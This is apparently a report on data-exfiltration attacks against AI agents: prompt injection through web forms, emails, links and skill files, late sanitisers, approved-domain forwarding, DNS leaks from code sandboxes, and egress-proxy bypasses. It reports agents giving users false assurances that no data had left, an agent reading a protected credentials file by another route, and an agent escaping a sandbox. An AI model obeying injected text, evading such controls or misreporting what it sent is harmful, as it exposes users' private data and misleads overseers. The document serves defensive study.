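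An approved domain can also get a new owner. In July 2025 the security company Noma reported a leak in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents that work with customer records. Noma named the leak ForcedLeak, and The Hacker News (2025) described it in September. The attacker planted instructions in a public web form for sales enquiries. When an employee later asked the agent to process the enquiry, the agent followed those instructions, looked up other customer data and sent it out in an image request.

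Salesforce had a content security policy, but one of the approved domains had expired and was for sale for about $5. Anyone who bought it would receive whatever Salesforce's pages sent there. Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, reported Noma as saying that the theft "would have been impossible" without this bypass.

Salesforce fixed the specific error by regaining the domain, and it began checking its agents' output against a list of trusted addresses. The check is useful, but it adds another list that someone has to maintain. PromptArmor advises Salesforce customers not to add broad entries that cover sites where anyone can publish content.

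Superhuman, an email program, leaked data through a domain that its policy allowed, the one used by Google Docs. Google Forms, which people use to run surveys, is on the same domain and is designed to accept responses contained in a web address. When the browser tried to load an image from such an address, it submitted the user's data to a form that the attacker owned. The leak involved neither an expired domain nor a forwarding service.

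PromptArmor's demonstration began with a malicious email in the user's inbox, which the user did not need to open. When the user asked for a summary of recent mail, a single answer leaked partial contents of more than 40 emails. PromptArmor reported the problem on Friday 5 December 2025. Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features the following Monday and deployed a first patch the next day. PromptArmor reported further findings in January, and Superhuman patched those the day before the joint disclosure on 12 January 2026.

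The same route worked against a different company's product a few months later. PromptArmor's *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data* describes how an attacker could make OpenAI's agent Codex, while it was reviewing a user's email, display an image that submitted the messages to the attacker's Google form. PromptArmor reported the flaw to OpenAI in April 2026, and OpenAI had fixed it by publication in May.

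A company can check that nobody else has bought its approved domains, but it is much harder to check that none of them will forward or store data for a stranger. The list of image sources for Copilot that Ravia published in 2025 has 29 different entries, including Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Eleven of the entries cover every subdomain of a site. Each of those sites may host many services built by different teams, and a new feature on any of them could let data out.

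### SearchLeak, where the image loaded before the filter ran

In June 2026, the security company Varonis disclosed a leak from the enterprise search page of Microsoft 365 Copilot. This time the sanitiser disabled the image, but only after the browser had requested it. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes three weaknesses, all of which were necessary for the attack.

The first weakness let an attacker give Copilot instructions through a link. Copilot's search page could take a query from its web address, and Copilot treated that query as a prompt and followed any instructions in it. An attacker could therefore write a link to Microsoft's real website containing an instruction to search the victim's mail. The victim only had to click the link for the prompt to run. Because the domain was genuine, phishing filters had no obvious reason to block the link.

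Most of the attacks described so far hid instructions in content that the model retrieved. Here the instruction took the place of the employee's own request, much as it did in Anthropic's internal exercise with Claude Code. Training the model to distrust emails and web pages would therefore have given little protection.

Copilot then searched with the employee's permissions, which could cover mail, calendar entries and company files. In the demonstration, it wrote an email's title into an image address. A title may contain a login code, which Varonis notes could help an attacker take over an account.

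The second weakness was in the timing of the sanitiser. Microsoft enclosed Copilot's output in a code block, which makes a browser print an image's code as text. That is a sound way to disable an image. However, Copilot streams its answers, so the browser displays each part as the model produces it, and the sanitiser ran only when the answer was complete. Events happened in this order:

1. The model wrote the image into its answer.
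2. The browser displayed the partial answer and requested the image.
3. The model finished.
4. The sanitiser turned the image into harmless text.

By the fourth step, the data had already been sent out. Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which of two processes acts first. The bug was easy to overlook because every image was disabled in the finished answer. To notice the leak, a tester would have had to watch the browser's network requests while the answer was still arriving.

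Varonis recommends sanitising the output when the browser renders it, not afterwards. If the answer is streamed, the code for an image can arrive in several pieces, and the first few characters may not show whether an image is coming. The sanitiser has to hold back uncertain text until enough has arrived to identify it, which adds a small delay. A simpler option is to show plain text during streaming and add links and images after the check.

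The third weakness was in the list of approved domains. Copilot's content security policy would have blocked a direct request to the attacker's server, but it allowed requests to Bing. When Bing searches by image, its servers fetch the picture from whatever address the request supplies. The browser contacted Bing, and Bing's servers contacted the attacker's server with the email title in the address.

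In EchoLeak, Teams had also forwarded requests from an approved domain. Between the two disclosures, Microsoft wrote that it protects against the general class of each reported flaw, yet a forwarding service on an approved domain worked again a year later. This doesn't mean that Microsoft ignored the problem, because search engines normally fetch things from the rest of the web, so a policy that approves all of Bing probably also approves something that forwards requests.

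Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical and published a record of it on 4 June as CVE-2026-42824. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) classes it as command injection, which fits the first weakness better than the other two. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, and there were no reports of attackers using it, according to ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click*.

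Varonis does not say which of the three weaknesses Microsoft removed. Fixing any one would have stopped this attack but could have left the other two available for another attack. Varonis advises security teams to review their approved domains and to treat any that fetch user-supplied URLs as a possible route for data leaks.

### Messages that another program displays

An agent that can send its output elsewhere can leak data even if the vendor sanitises every answer perfectly. In May 2026, PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* described such a case in Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft agent that carries out office tasks with the user's permissions. According to Microsoft's documentation, Cowork asks for approval before it sends an email or posts a Teams message, but PromptArmor reported that it sent messages to the user's own account immediately, without asking. Users had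 no setting to change this.

The exception allowed leaks even though the messages went only to the user, because they could contain images from outside websites. The images loaded when the user opened the message in Teams or Outlook, and their addresses contained download links for the user's files. These links work for anyone who has them, so a short image request could give away a whole document.

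The attack succeeded in all five of PromptArmor's trials, and it also worked when the researchers selected Claude Opus 4.7. Five trials are too few to estimate the success rate, but five successes in a row would be almost impossible if that rate were the 0.1% that Anthropic reported for single attempts against that model on a benchmark.

Where the injected text was placed probably explains much of the difference. PromptArmor put it in a skill, a file of instructions that users add to teach the agent a task. An agent has good reason to follow instructions in a skill, but it is only supposed to read an email. A low failure rate on a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that an agent will resist injected text that the user has installed as instructions.

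PromptArmor presents this as a risk in the design, not a specific bug, and reports no fix from Microsoft. It suggests that administrators reduce what each user can access. They can also block downloads of sensitive files from SharePoint, but people can then view those files only in a browser, not in Word or Excel.

Microsoft's account of its defences recommends asking for the user's consent when other safeguards are not enough. That still seems right, but the Cowork case shows that it matters which exceptions a company allows. The company has to consider both who will receive a message and what the receiving program will do with it.

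### Which gaps a patch can close

The missed link format, the expired domain and the late sanitiser were ordinary bugs with clear fixes. Each defence would have worked if the vendor had implemented or maintained it correctly.

Superhuman's problem was structural, because its policy and Google's form service both worked as intended. A content security policy that approves a domain applies equally to the company's account there and an attacker's. Removing the domain blocks that route but also blocks the images the company wanted to show. Leaks through forwarding services are partly bugs, since the services' owners can restrict what they fetch, but a long list of approved domains is likely to include another such service. The Cowork leak is structural for a different reason, since Teams and Outlook load images under their own rules.

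Browser makers may soon offer a broader control. WICG's *Connection Allowlists*, an unofficial proposal edited by Mike West of Google, would give a page a single list of servers it may contact, which would close gaps between the separate rules of today's content security policies. Helme, who writes about web security, says the list would cover every outbound connection from the page, including some that those policies cannot control. The list would not have stopped SearchLeak if it had included Bing, because the page contacted only Bing.

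The more reliable remedy is to stop the browser from automatically loading any address the model wrote. After reporting a similar weakness in Notion AI in December 2025, PromptArmor recommended that Notion load outside images only with the user's explicit approval. It also recommended a strong content security policy and an image server that attackers cannot use to redirect requests.

Reddy and Gujral suggest a signed media proxy, a server that delivers an image only if the image's address carries a valid, unexpired signature. The application signs the addresses of images it has chosen to show. An address the model invented has no signature, so the proxy rejects it. This comes close to Lampson's masking, but it fails if the application signs whatever addresses appear in the model's answer.

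Reddy and Gujral also rate eight defences against each step of an attack like EchoLeak. They expect a strict content security policy to block both forwarding services and leaks that need no click. EchoLeak got past Microsoft's policy through a forwarding service, so the rating can hold only for a policy that excludes every such service. They describe the ratings in one place as results of "our tests" but say elsewhere that they ran no experiments, so the ratings are best read as informed judgements.

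### Why scanning for secrets misses reworded data

Another kind of filter ignores addresses and looks for the private data itself. It may recognise a password or card number by its format, or compare outgoing text with a list of known secrets. These filters can catch a login key that the model copies exactly. Reddy and Gujral recommend them as one layer of protection, but expect monitoring for personal data and suspicious addresses to fail against a leak like EchoLeak.

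In Ravia's demonstration, the malicious email contained instructions for Copilot to pick the most sensitive information in its context, without naming specific data. The defender therefore had no particular string to look for, and the information Copilot picked could differ from one employee to the next.

Much valuable information has no fixed form. Suppose a company file says, "We will announce the purchase of Northwind on 3 March." A scanner with a copy of the file can detect that sentence, but it is unlikely to detect a statement that the firm is about to buy its main competitor early in the spring. The paraphrase shares almost no words with the original, yet it gives the attacker nearly as much information. A language model can paraphrase the sentence in any number of ways or languages. It can also split the information between several requests, as in the Silent Egress experiment.

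A second language model could compare meanings instead of words and would catch some paraphrases, but the defence would again be probabilistic, and an attacker could look for wording that gets past it. A stricter filter could also block useful answers, because they often have to contain private information. If Alice asks for her account number, it belongs in the text she reads, but including it in the address of an image on an outside server is a leak. A filter can tell these cases apart only by considering where the data will go.

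An image request can leak private information even if the address contains none. Microsoft points out that an agent can leak a single bit by calling or not calling a tool, if the attacker can observe the effect. Similarly, if the model includes an image from an outside server only when a certain fact about Alice is true, the attacker learns the fact from whether the request arrives, and a scanner that reads the request finds no private data to block.

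## Does a sandbox without internet access keep data inside?

The leaks through images and links happened when a browser or messaging program displayed the model's output. Many agents also run code, for example to analyse a spreadsheet, and vendors often run that code in a sandbox that cannot open internet connections. Data can still get out if the code can look up domain names. In March 2026, researchers described this weakness in ChatGPT and an Amazon service. OpenAI had already fixed it, and Amazon fixed it in April.

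### How a name lookup crosses the boundary

Computers on the internet find each other by numerical address, while people and most programs use names such as example.com. The Domain Name System, or DNS, translates the names into addresses. Each domain has a server that translates the names within it, and the domain's owner can run that server.

A program that needs the address for a domain name sends the name to a resolver, a server that looks up addresses for other machines. The company or cloud provider that runs the network usually runs the resolver too. If the resolver doesn't already have the answer, it forwards the query until it reaches the server responsible for that domain. The reply comes back the same way.

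Suppose a firewall blocks every connection from a sandbox to the internet but lets the sandbox use a DNS resolver. The code inside never contacts an outside server itself, but when it looks up a name, the resolver sends that name to an outside server. Because the code chooses the name, it can use it to pass information to whoever runs that server. The reply can also bring information into the sandbox.

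The forwarding services in EchoLeak and SearchLeak caused a similar problem because a Microsoft server made the request that the browser could not. A DNS resolver's purpose is to forward queries, whereas those services forwarded requests as one feature among many. A DNS leak is a covert channel, though security reports often call it a side channel.

The leak is also easy to miss in testing. A program normally looks up a server's name before connecting to it, so a firewall can block the connection after the lookup has gone out. When the security company BeyondTrust (2026) tested Amazon's service, the command inside the sandbox appeared to fail, but the researchers' server had received the lookup. An engineer who tested the sandbox by trying to open a web page would have concluded that the isolation worked.

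### The ChatGPT code environment

Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes the safeguards OpenAI had placed on data leaving ChatGPT. The web search tool would not send sensitive chat content in its queries. The environment where ChatGPT runs Python code could not open outbound connections. Custom versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, could send data to outside services through a feature called Actions, but only after the user had seen the destination and the data and approved the transfer.

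The researchers tried to open an outbound connection from the code environment, and it failed as intended. But the environment still resolved domain names, which was enough to get data out.

An attacker could exploit this in two ways. One was to publish a prompt on a website or forum, presented as a productivity tip or a trick for unlocking paid features, and wait for people to paste it into ChatGPT. Every later message in the conversation could then leak. The instruction came from the user, as in Anthropic's internal exercise with Claude Code.

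The other way was to build the instruction into a GPT, so that the victim only had to use the GPT normally. Officially, people who build GPTs have no access to their users' conversations, but the flaw could have let them read those conversations.

Check Point demonstrated the second method with a GPT that acted as a personal doctor. The user uploaded a PDF of lab results that included the patient's name, described some symptoms, and asked for help interpreting the results. The GPT gave a medical assessment as intended, while the researchers' server received the patient's identity and the assessment.

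ChatGPT showed no approval prompt. According to Check Point Research, the model treated the code environment as unable to send data out, so it did not handle the lookups as a transfer that it should resist or refer to the user. When the user asked whether the uploaded data had been sent anywhere, ChatGPT confidently said it had not and that the file was only in a secure internal location.

That answer was false, but it followed from the model's assumptions about its environment. A model gets no information about the network traffic its code causes unless a tool reports it. Its answer about whether data has left therefore reflects those assumptions, and the user needs a record from the network to find out what happened.

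DNS carries less data than an ordinary web connection, but this limit is poor protection against leaks. In the doctor demonstration, the attacker didn't need the whole PDF because the model had already reduced it to the part that mattered.

The researchers then used the channel to run commands in the code environment from outside and receive the results. Neither passed through the model, so the safety checks on ChatGPT's actions and answers did not apply to them. Better resistance to injection might have prevented the first step, but it could not have controlled what the attacker did afterwards.

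OpenAI treated the behaviour as a flaw and finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026, more than five weeks before Check Point published its findings. OpenAI told Check Point that it had already identified the underlying problem internally. Check Point's report describes demonstrations and does not mention any theft from real users or explain how OpenAI closed the channel.

### Amazon's "Sandbox" mode

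Amazon Web Services (AWS) changed its position on whether very similar behaviour was a flaw. Its Bedrock AgentCore service includes a code interpreter that runs code for customers' agents and has three network settings. Public mode has no restrictions. For Sandbox mode, AWS originally promised "complete isolation with no external access". VPC mode puts the interpreter in a private network that the customer configures.

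BeyondTrust researcher Kinnaird McQuade found that Sandbox mode still allowed lookups of public domain names, and reported it on 1 September 2025. AWS reproduced the result three days later, but its security team asked for a full demonstration of two-way communication, which McQuade supplied in October. AWS deployed a fix on 1 November. Later that month it told the researchers that it had rolled the fix back "due to other factors" and was working on a more robust one. On 23 December it said it would not fix the problem and would instead change the documentation to describe "limited external network access".

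AWS said publicly that its services were "operating as expected". Sandbox mode was supposed to let code reach S3, Amazon's storage service, and AWS had enabled name resolution to make that work. BeyondTrust agrees that customers had wanted S3 access.

The explanation accounts for only some of the lookups. Code that uses S3 has to resolve Amazon's domain names, but not names in a third party's domain. AWS had also given the report a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, which is hard to reconcile with calling the behaviour expected. Customers who had read the original documentation had good reason to think that no data could leave the sandbox.

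BeyondTrust published its findings on 16 March 2026, and AWS closed the channel on 15 April. According to BeyondTrust's updated report, data can no longer leave this way. AWS made its statement about expected behaviour before that change. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also found a way around Sandbox mode through DNS.

How much data could leak depended on the role that the AWS customer assigned to the interpreter, which set its permissions. The default role in Amazon's starter toolkit could read every S3 file in the customer's account and every password or key in its secrets store, and it had full access to the customer's DynamoDB databases. An agent that needed one spreadsheet could therefore have exposed most of a company's cloud data. BeyondTrust points out that it is easy to give the interpreter too much access, since other parts of AgentCore can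 use the same role and may need permissions that the interpreter does not.

An attacker would first have to get code running in the interpreter. One way is prompt injection, which BeyondTrust demonstrated with a data file that contained instructions. Another is a compromised software library. The interpreter includes more than 270 outside packages, and a malicious one could start sending data as soon as a program loaded it. Training the model to resist injection would not stop that, but blocking lookups would work in either case.

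### SalesBleed, a leak from outside any code sandbox

In September 2026 the security company Zenity disclosed a set of flaws in Salesforce's Agentforce, which it named SalesBleed. Antipov (2026), in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM*, describes the data leaving in requests for images and link previews. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, describes the leak as DNS-based. The two accounts are compatible because a program has to look up a server's name before requesting an image from it, though in Antipov's account the image request carries the data. Unlike the data in the two DNS cases above, this data did not come out of a sandbox for running code.

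Like ForcedLeak, the attack began with instructions planted in a public sales enquiry form. It got past the check on trusted addresses that Salesforce had added after ForcedLeak, because the check handled some addresses incorrectly.

In Zenity's demonstration, an employee asked Agentforce to process the enquiry, and the agent collected company names, deal sizes and email addresses from other records. The employee's browser then sent the data out by loading an image in the answer. In a second version, Slack sent it by fetching a link preview. Neither version required anyone to click. The malicious enquiry also stayed in the database, so the attack could work any time someone asked about it.

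Agentforce could tell the employee that security policy had blocked the content even though the request had already gone out. The ChatGPT user got a similar false assurance. Agentforce's safeguard did act, but too late, as in SearchLeak.

Another flaw let the agent post in Slack without the user's approval and without clearly showing who had prompted the message. An outsider could use this to send phishing messages that appeared to come from a trusted company tool.

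Salesforce treated these problems as flaws. Zenity reported them on 1 June. According to Poireault, Salesforce fixed the address check on 18 August, and Antipov writes that the fix was confirmed the next day. Salesforce had fixed the rest by 21 September, and Agentforce now asks the user by default before it takes risky actions in Slack. 三村 (2026) reports in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* that Zenity says its published attack no longer works, and that public sources show no sign of real attackers using it.

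A stricter code sandbox, even one that controlled lookups, would not have prevented SalesBleed. The browser and Slack made the requests. Both need internet access to work, and the sandbox's controls would not have applied to them.

### What it costs to control lookups

The surest way to prevent DNS leaks from a code sandbox is to give it no DNS resolver and no route to one elsewhere. The code then can't send data to an outside server in the names it looks up. This suits jobs where other software can copy the files in and the results out, such as producing a chart from a spreadsheet.

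Turning off the resolver breaks anything the code would normally reach by name, including cloud storage and sites for downloading software packages. An engineer can write a few fixed addresses into the sandbox by hand, but the list will eventually break because cloud services change their addresses. AWS never explained the "other factors" that made it withdraw its first fix, but Sandbox mode needs lookups to reach S3, which shows why a vendor can't always turn the resolver off.

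The second option is a resolver that answers only for approved names, so code could look up S3 but not an unapproved domain. Timing is critical, as it was with SearchLeak's late sanitiser, so the resolver must refuse a query before forwarding it. If it forwards the query and then withholds the answer, the code gets an error, but the outside server has already received the name.

Approving names one at a time is safer than approving a whole domain, because the domain's owner may have given customers control of some subdomains. It is also safer than blocking known malicious domains, because an attacker can register a new one that isn't on any blocklist.

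But someone has to maintain the approved list, and a missing entry can look to users like a broken program. AWS's VPC mode gives customers this kind of control. BeyondTrust recommends it for sensitive work, together with Amazon's DNS firewall, but customers also have to set up private connections to each service and several layers of network rules. AWS describes Sandbox mode as needing minimal configuration, which is presumably why customers chose it. A small team that uses Sandbox mode depends on AWS to have restricted lookups properly.

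Monitoring is the third defence, and the easiest to add to a working system. The operator records domain lookups and investigates unusual ones, such as a sudden burst of lookups for a domain no one in the company has used before. Monitoring doesn't break anything, and it can reveal a channel the designers overlooked.

But monitoring usually detects a leak after some of the data has gone. An attacker willing to wait can also keep the number of lookups low, and a patient's name and diagnosis fit in a few. Strict alarms will flag harmless software that makes unusual lookups, and someone has to be available to investigate. The logs may contain the leaked data, so they need protection too. Monitoring is most useful with a restricted resolver, because there are fewer lookups to examine and an unapproved one is immediately suspicious.

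Restricting lookups prevents only leaks through DNS. If the sandbox is allowed to connect to approved servers, data could still leak through any server that accepts it and passes it on.

### Files that a trusted program runs later

Data can also get out after the sandboxed code has finished. Coding agents work on files in a user's project, and programs outside the sandbox open the same files. Some files contain settings that make those programs run a command. An agent that can write such a file can therefore cause a command to run outside the sandbox without making a network request itself.

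In July, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) of the company Pillar Security reported several weaknesses of this kind in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*. They tested the coding tools Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent could bypass the sandbox without breaking it, just by writing something that a trusted program outside would later run, load, scan or treat as safe.

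This can leak data because the outside program may have the user's full access to files and the internet. Even a sandbox with no resolver and no connections gives no protection against a command that runs outside it. The command may run only when the user next opens the project, long after the agent has finished its task, which makes the cause harder to trace.

The vendors disagreed about how serious the reports were. Miner (2026) counts seven findings and summarises the responses in *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran*. Cursor fixed the problems in its product. OpenAI patched one weakness in Codex and classed another report as informational. The Gemini CLI team pointed to its documentation. Google downgraded two reports about Antigravity because it considered the weaknesses hard to exploit, and Pillar lists no fix for either.

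Pillar recommends treating any project setting that can trigger a command as sensitive. A tool could block the agent from changing such settings, or ask the user to review the change first. But it is hard to know which files to protect. Miner notes that one of the Cursor findings involved a settings file meant for a different company's product, which Cursor also accepted. As tools adopt each other's formats, more files can start a program, and no single company is responsible for all of them.

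Editing project files is a coding agent's main job, so users who have to review every change will soon approve changes without reading them. Requiring review only for files that other programs execute automatically would interrupt users less often, but it works only if the list of those files is complete. For work that produces only a report or a chart, it is simpler to copy out that one result and delete everything else in the sandbox.

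### What isolation does protect

Sandboxes still provide useful protection. Both sandboxes had a gap in their network restrictions, but neither demonstration broke the isolation between the code and the host computer. Check Point's researchers could run commands inside the Linux environment that ChatGPT had created for running code, but Check Point does not report reaching other users' conversations or OpenAI's own systems. BeyondTrust praised AWS for running each interpreter in its own lightweight virtual machine, which it considered stronger isolation than some competitors offered.

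The sandbox boundary stops hostile code from freely reading a user's disk or damaging the machine it runs on. It also means the code can directly steal only what is in the sandbox. This limit is useful only if the operator keeps the data and permissions in the sandbox to a minimum. Code in a sandbox that holds a single spreadsheet can leak only that file, while code in an AgentCore interpreter with the default role could fetch and leak secrets from across a company's account.

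Reducing those permissions helps even against a channel nobody has discovered yet. If an agent only needs to calculate average sales by region, the operator can remove customers' names before the data enters the sandbox. Code running there could still leak the sales figures, but not the names.

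## Does restricting the network to approved destinations close the gap?

Restricting the network to approved destinations only partly closes the gap. An allowlist blocked every leak in the Silent Egress test, but the attacker's server in that test was plainly not on the list. Real agents need access to code hosts, model providers and other services that anyone can use, including an attacker. Between November 2025 and October 2026, researchers showed that data could leave four products through destinations or programs that the products' own rules allowed.

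### How an egress proxy decides

An egress proxy is a program that stands between a sandbox and the internet and enforces the allowlist. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code and Tuttle (2026), in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, on the firewall that the cloud company Vercel built for its sandboxes, describe much the same sequence:

1. Code in the sandbox tries to connect to a host such as github.com. It has no direct route to the internet, so the connection either reaches the proxy or fails.
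2. The proxy reads the host name that the code requested.
3. The proxy compares the name with the allowlist and refuses the connection if nothing matches. Some products ask the user at this point instead.
4. If the name matches, the proxy connects to the host and passes data in both directions.

Both proxies run outside the sandbox, so the code inside can't switch them off. Claude Code directs programs to its proxy through settings that many programs read. Programs that ignore those settings can't connect at all. Most database drivers ignore them, so they fail even when their host is on the approved list. Vercel's firewall redirects every connection automatically. It also applies the same domain rules to name lookups, through which data could leave the ChatGPT and Amazon sandboxes.

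Approving a domain name does not always close the gap, because whoever controls the domain chooses which IP address it resolves to. That address could belong to a private service on the user's own machine. Claude Code's proxy now blocks approved names that resolve only to local addresses, but versions before 2.1.284 connected to any address an approved name resolved to.

### What the proxy can read

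TLS, the protocol behind addresses that begin with "https", encrypts most web traffic. At the start of a connection, a program normally sends the host name unencrypted so that a server hosting several sites can present the right certificate. The proxy can read that name and apply the allowlist without decrypting anything. After that, it can measure how much data passes and when, but encryption hides which page the code requests, which account it uses and what it sends.

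A filter that checks host names also relies on the name the program supplies, which may not be its real destination. When many sites share the same servers, a program can give an approved name as it opens the connection, then request a different site inside the encrypted traffic. This is called domain fronting. Anthropic warns that code in Claude Code's sandbox might be able to reach unapproved hosts this way, and Docker, which makes widely used software for isolating programs, describes the weakness as inherent to HTTPS proxying.

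The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to check more than the destination's name. It presents its own certificate in place of the site's, reads the request, and sends it on over a second encrypted connection. This works only if the sandbox trusts the authority that signed the proxy's certificate. Cloudflare (2026) creates a separate authority for each sandbox and keeps its private key outside, so a key stolen from one sandbox would not expose the traffic of another.

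### Why read-only access still leaks

A proxy that can read a whole request can also block it based on its method. GET asks for a page, while POST normally submits something, such as a form or a file. OpenAI's Codex lets users limit an agent to GET and two other methods that are only supposed to read data. The proxy can't enforce this limit on requests it can't read, so when Codex runs on a user's own computer, its read-only mode turns off one type of encrypted tunnel, according to *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (Vaughan, 2026).

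This limit stops ordinary uploads. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* gives the example of an injected instruction that makes Codex send the description of the user's latest code change to an outsider. The limit would block this request because it uses POST.

But a GET request can still carry private data in its address, as it did with Alice's account number and the emails of Superhuman's users. By convention, a GET request shouldn't change anything on the server, but the server can still record the address, and its owner can read the record. Allowing only GET requests also prevents an agent from publishing code or saving its results to most online services, which is often why it needed a connection.

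### Approved services that accept data from anyone

Claude Cowork could leak files to an attacker's Anthropic account because its allowlist had to include Anthropic's API, which other customers also use and which can store files. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, published in January 2026, showed that the injected instruction could supply the attacker's own API key for the upload. The attacker could then ask Claude questions about the stolen files.

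In the demonstration, the user gave Cowork a folder of property documents and a skill file of the sort people share online. Text hidden in the skill made the agent upload a loan estimate containing financial details and partial social security numbers. Cowork never asked for approval. The attack worked with the small model Claude Haiku and, in a different scenario, with Claude Opus 4.5, which resisted injection better. According to PromptArmor, Johann Rehberger had reported the same weakness in Claude's chat product before Cowork existed, and Anthropic had acknowledged it but not fixed it.

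Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. It now describes the list as a grant of capabilities, since approving a domain approves everything that anyone can do there. Its fix is a proxy that has to decrypt traffic to its API to check for the session's own credentials. The proxy has to run on the user's side, inside Cowork's virtual machine, because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from any other customer's. Code that took over the whole virtual machine could therefore attack this proxy more easily than one outside the machine, such as Vercel's.

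PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* reported in November 2025 that the default browser allowlist in Antigravity, Google's coding tool, included a public request-logging site. Developers use such sites for testing, and anyone can create an address there and read every request sent to it. In the demonstration, an instruction hidden in an online programming guide made Antigravity's agent gather credentials and code from the user's project and visit such an address with the data in the URL.

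Limiting the agent to GET requests would not have stopped the leak, because it happened through an ordinary page visit. An account rule like Anthropic's would not have stopped it either, because visiting the page didn't require an account. The attack did require the user to have turned on Antigravity's browser tools. It also bypassed a setting meant to keep the agent from reading the credentials file. The agent's file reader obeyed the setting, but the agent then read the file another way.

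Google warned new users that the tool could leak data. PromptArmor published without first reporting the flaw, saying Google had indicated it already knew of such risks. Google listed leaks through Antigravity's browser agent as a known issue it was working to fix, according to Willison (2026), in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*. Neither PromptArmor nor Willison reports that Google had removed the entry from the list of approved destinations. Most users would have lost very little if it had, whereas Cowork could not work without Anthropic's interface.

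### Approved servers that contact other servers

EchoLeak and SearchLeak got past browsers' content policies because an approved server passed the data on. Egress proxies can fail the same way. On 12 October 2026, the security company AIR disclosed such a flaw in Vercel Sandbox, whose firewall Tuttle had described two months earlier.

*Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the flaw let code in the sandbox trigger a request to an attacker's server by sending a specially made digital certificate to an approved server. That request could carry data out, even though the sandbox had contacted only the approved server.

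Niv Hoffman, AIR's chief technology officer, called the leak very hard to patch and said Vercel had told the researchers it needed time because it did not yet know how to fix it. No patch existed when Smalley's article appeared on 13 October. The flaw appeared to be old, and AIR had found no evidence that anyone had exploited it but couldn't rule that out.

Vercel's rules limit which servers the sandbox may contact, but not what those servers do next. That depends on the servers' owners and software, which is part of why the leak is hard to prevent. Outsiders can find such flaws, and Vercel had invited them to try. ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox* describes a bounty programme that challenged participants to "defeat the sandbox firewall".

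In at least one real incident, an agent escaped its sandbox through an approved server. The server was a package proxy, which fetches software for other machines, and the agent used a flaw in it to get out during an intrusion into the internal systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (GitLab, 2026).

### Approved programs put to another use

Nvidia's NemoClaw, which runs the OpenClaw agent in a sandbox, is stricter than a plain allowlist because each rule pairs a destination with the programs that may contact it. A program allowed to reach GitHub for work on code can't use that permission to send files to another host (NVIDIA, 2026). An unfamiliar program can't connect to GitHub directly, but it may be able to start an approved program and have it make the connection.

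*Thinking Outside The Box* (Pearl, 2026) describes two demonstrations of this by the security company Lasso. In the first, a user asked the agent, OpenClaw, to build a project from a malicious code repository. Installing the project ran a script that used the approved GitHub programs to publish the agent's configuration file, including its access keys, where the attacker could read it. OpenClaw recognised the script as malicious only after the keys had been published.

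In the second demonstration, a malicious software package tested which approved programs could reach which destinations. It then sent the sandbox's recent command history to the researchers' server on the chat service Discord. It also changed the file of standing instructions that the agent reads in every session, so it would keep influencing the agent after the task ended.

The sandbox enforced its rules correctly throughout, but the rules did not cover the purpose of a connection, and a coding agent has to install packages, run code and publish changes. Pearl adds that the routes are interchangeable, so if one is closed, an attacker can try another.

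Nvidia told Lasso that the findings were outside the scope of its vulnerability programme because NemoClaw uses a sandbox to limit the effects of such injections. Pearl thinks the sandbox did not limit them enough. It did keep the attack away from the user's computer. Pearl said in an interview for TechTalks' *Why sandboxing OpenClaw doesn’t stop data exfiltration* that without the sandbox, the same attack would have compromised the whole machine. But the sandbox did little to protect the keys inside it, which OpenClaw stored as plain text.

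The demonstrations are weaker evidence about NemoClaw as Nvidia shipped it, because the researchers made four changes by hand before testing. For instance, they installed one of the GitHub programs and gave another program access to Discord. Pearl argues that ordinary users would do the same. The tested version was also an early alpha, and Pearl writes that later versions had resolved three of the four gaps.

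NemoClaw's default destinations included GitHub, the messaging service Telegram and Anthropic's interface, according to NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026). Strangers can have accounts on all of them, so approving the program and the host does not control whose account receives the data.

### What Codex and Claude Code allow

OpenAI gave the cloud version of Codex internet access in June 2025 but left it off by default, which Willison considered sensible. OpenAI's documentation still describes this default. A set-up script first uses full internet access to download software, and then the agent works offline. The user's stored secrets are available only during set-up.

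Users who turn on internet access can write their own allowlist, allow everything, or choose a preset list of 71 domains for downloading common software. The preset saves them from working out by trial and error which hosts a project needs. But Embrace The Red's *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent* pointed out that the preset includes azure.com, and that anyone can rent a Microsoft server with an address under that domain. OpenAI's documentation still lists azure.com in the preset.

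PromptArmor's *Configuring Codex Securely Across Every Platform and Use Case* (2026) rates the preset as high-risk and reported in May that an attack through azure.com still worked. Attackers can also use a popular preset to learn in advance which destinations many users will have approved. PromptArmor recommends leaving network access off or, if a task needs it, starting from an empty list and adding vetted hosts.

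Codex on a user's own computer also has no network access by default, and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes an optional proxy with domain rules. When OpenAI's own staff use Codex, it can reach expected destinations, is always blocked from some others, and needs approval for unfamiliar domains.

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. Without it, Claude Code relies on permission rules for which commands may run and when to ask the user. When a user turns the sandbox on, the allowlist starts empty, and by default the user decides whether to allow a new host the first time a command needs it. In auto mode, Claude instead lists the hosts each command needs, a second model reviews the list, and any approval lasts only until the command ends. An organisation can also set Claude Code to refuse every host that isn't on the allowlist without asking.

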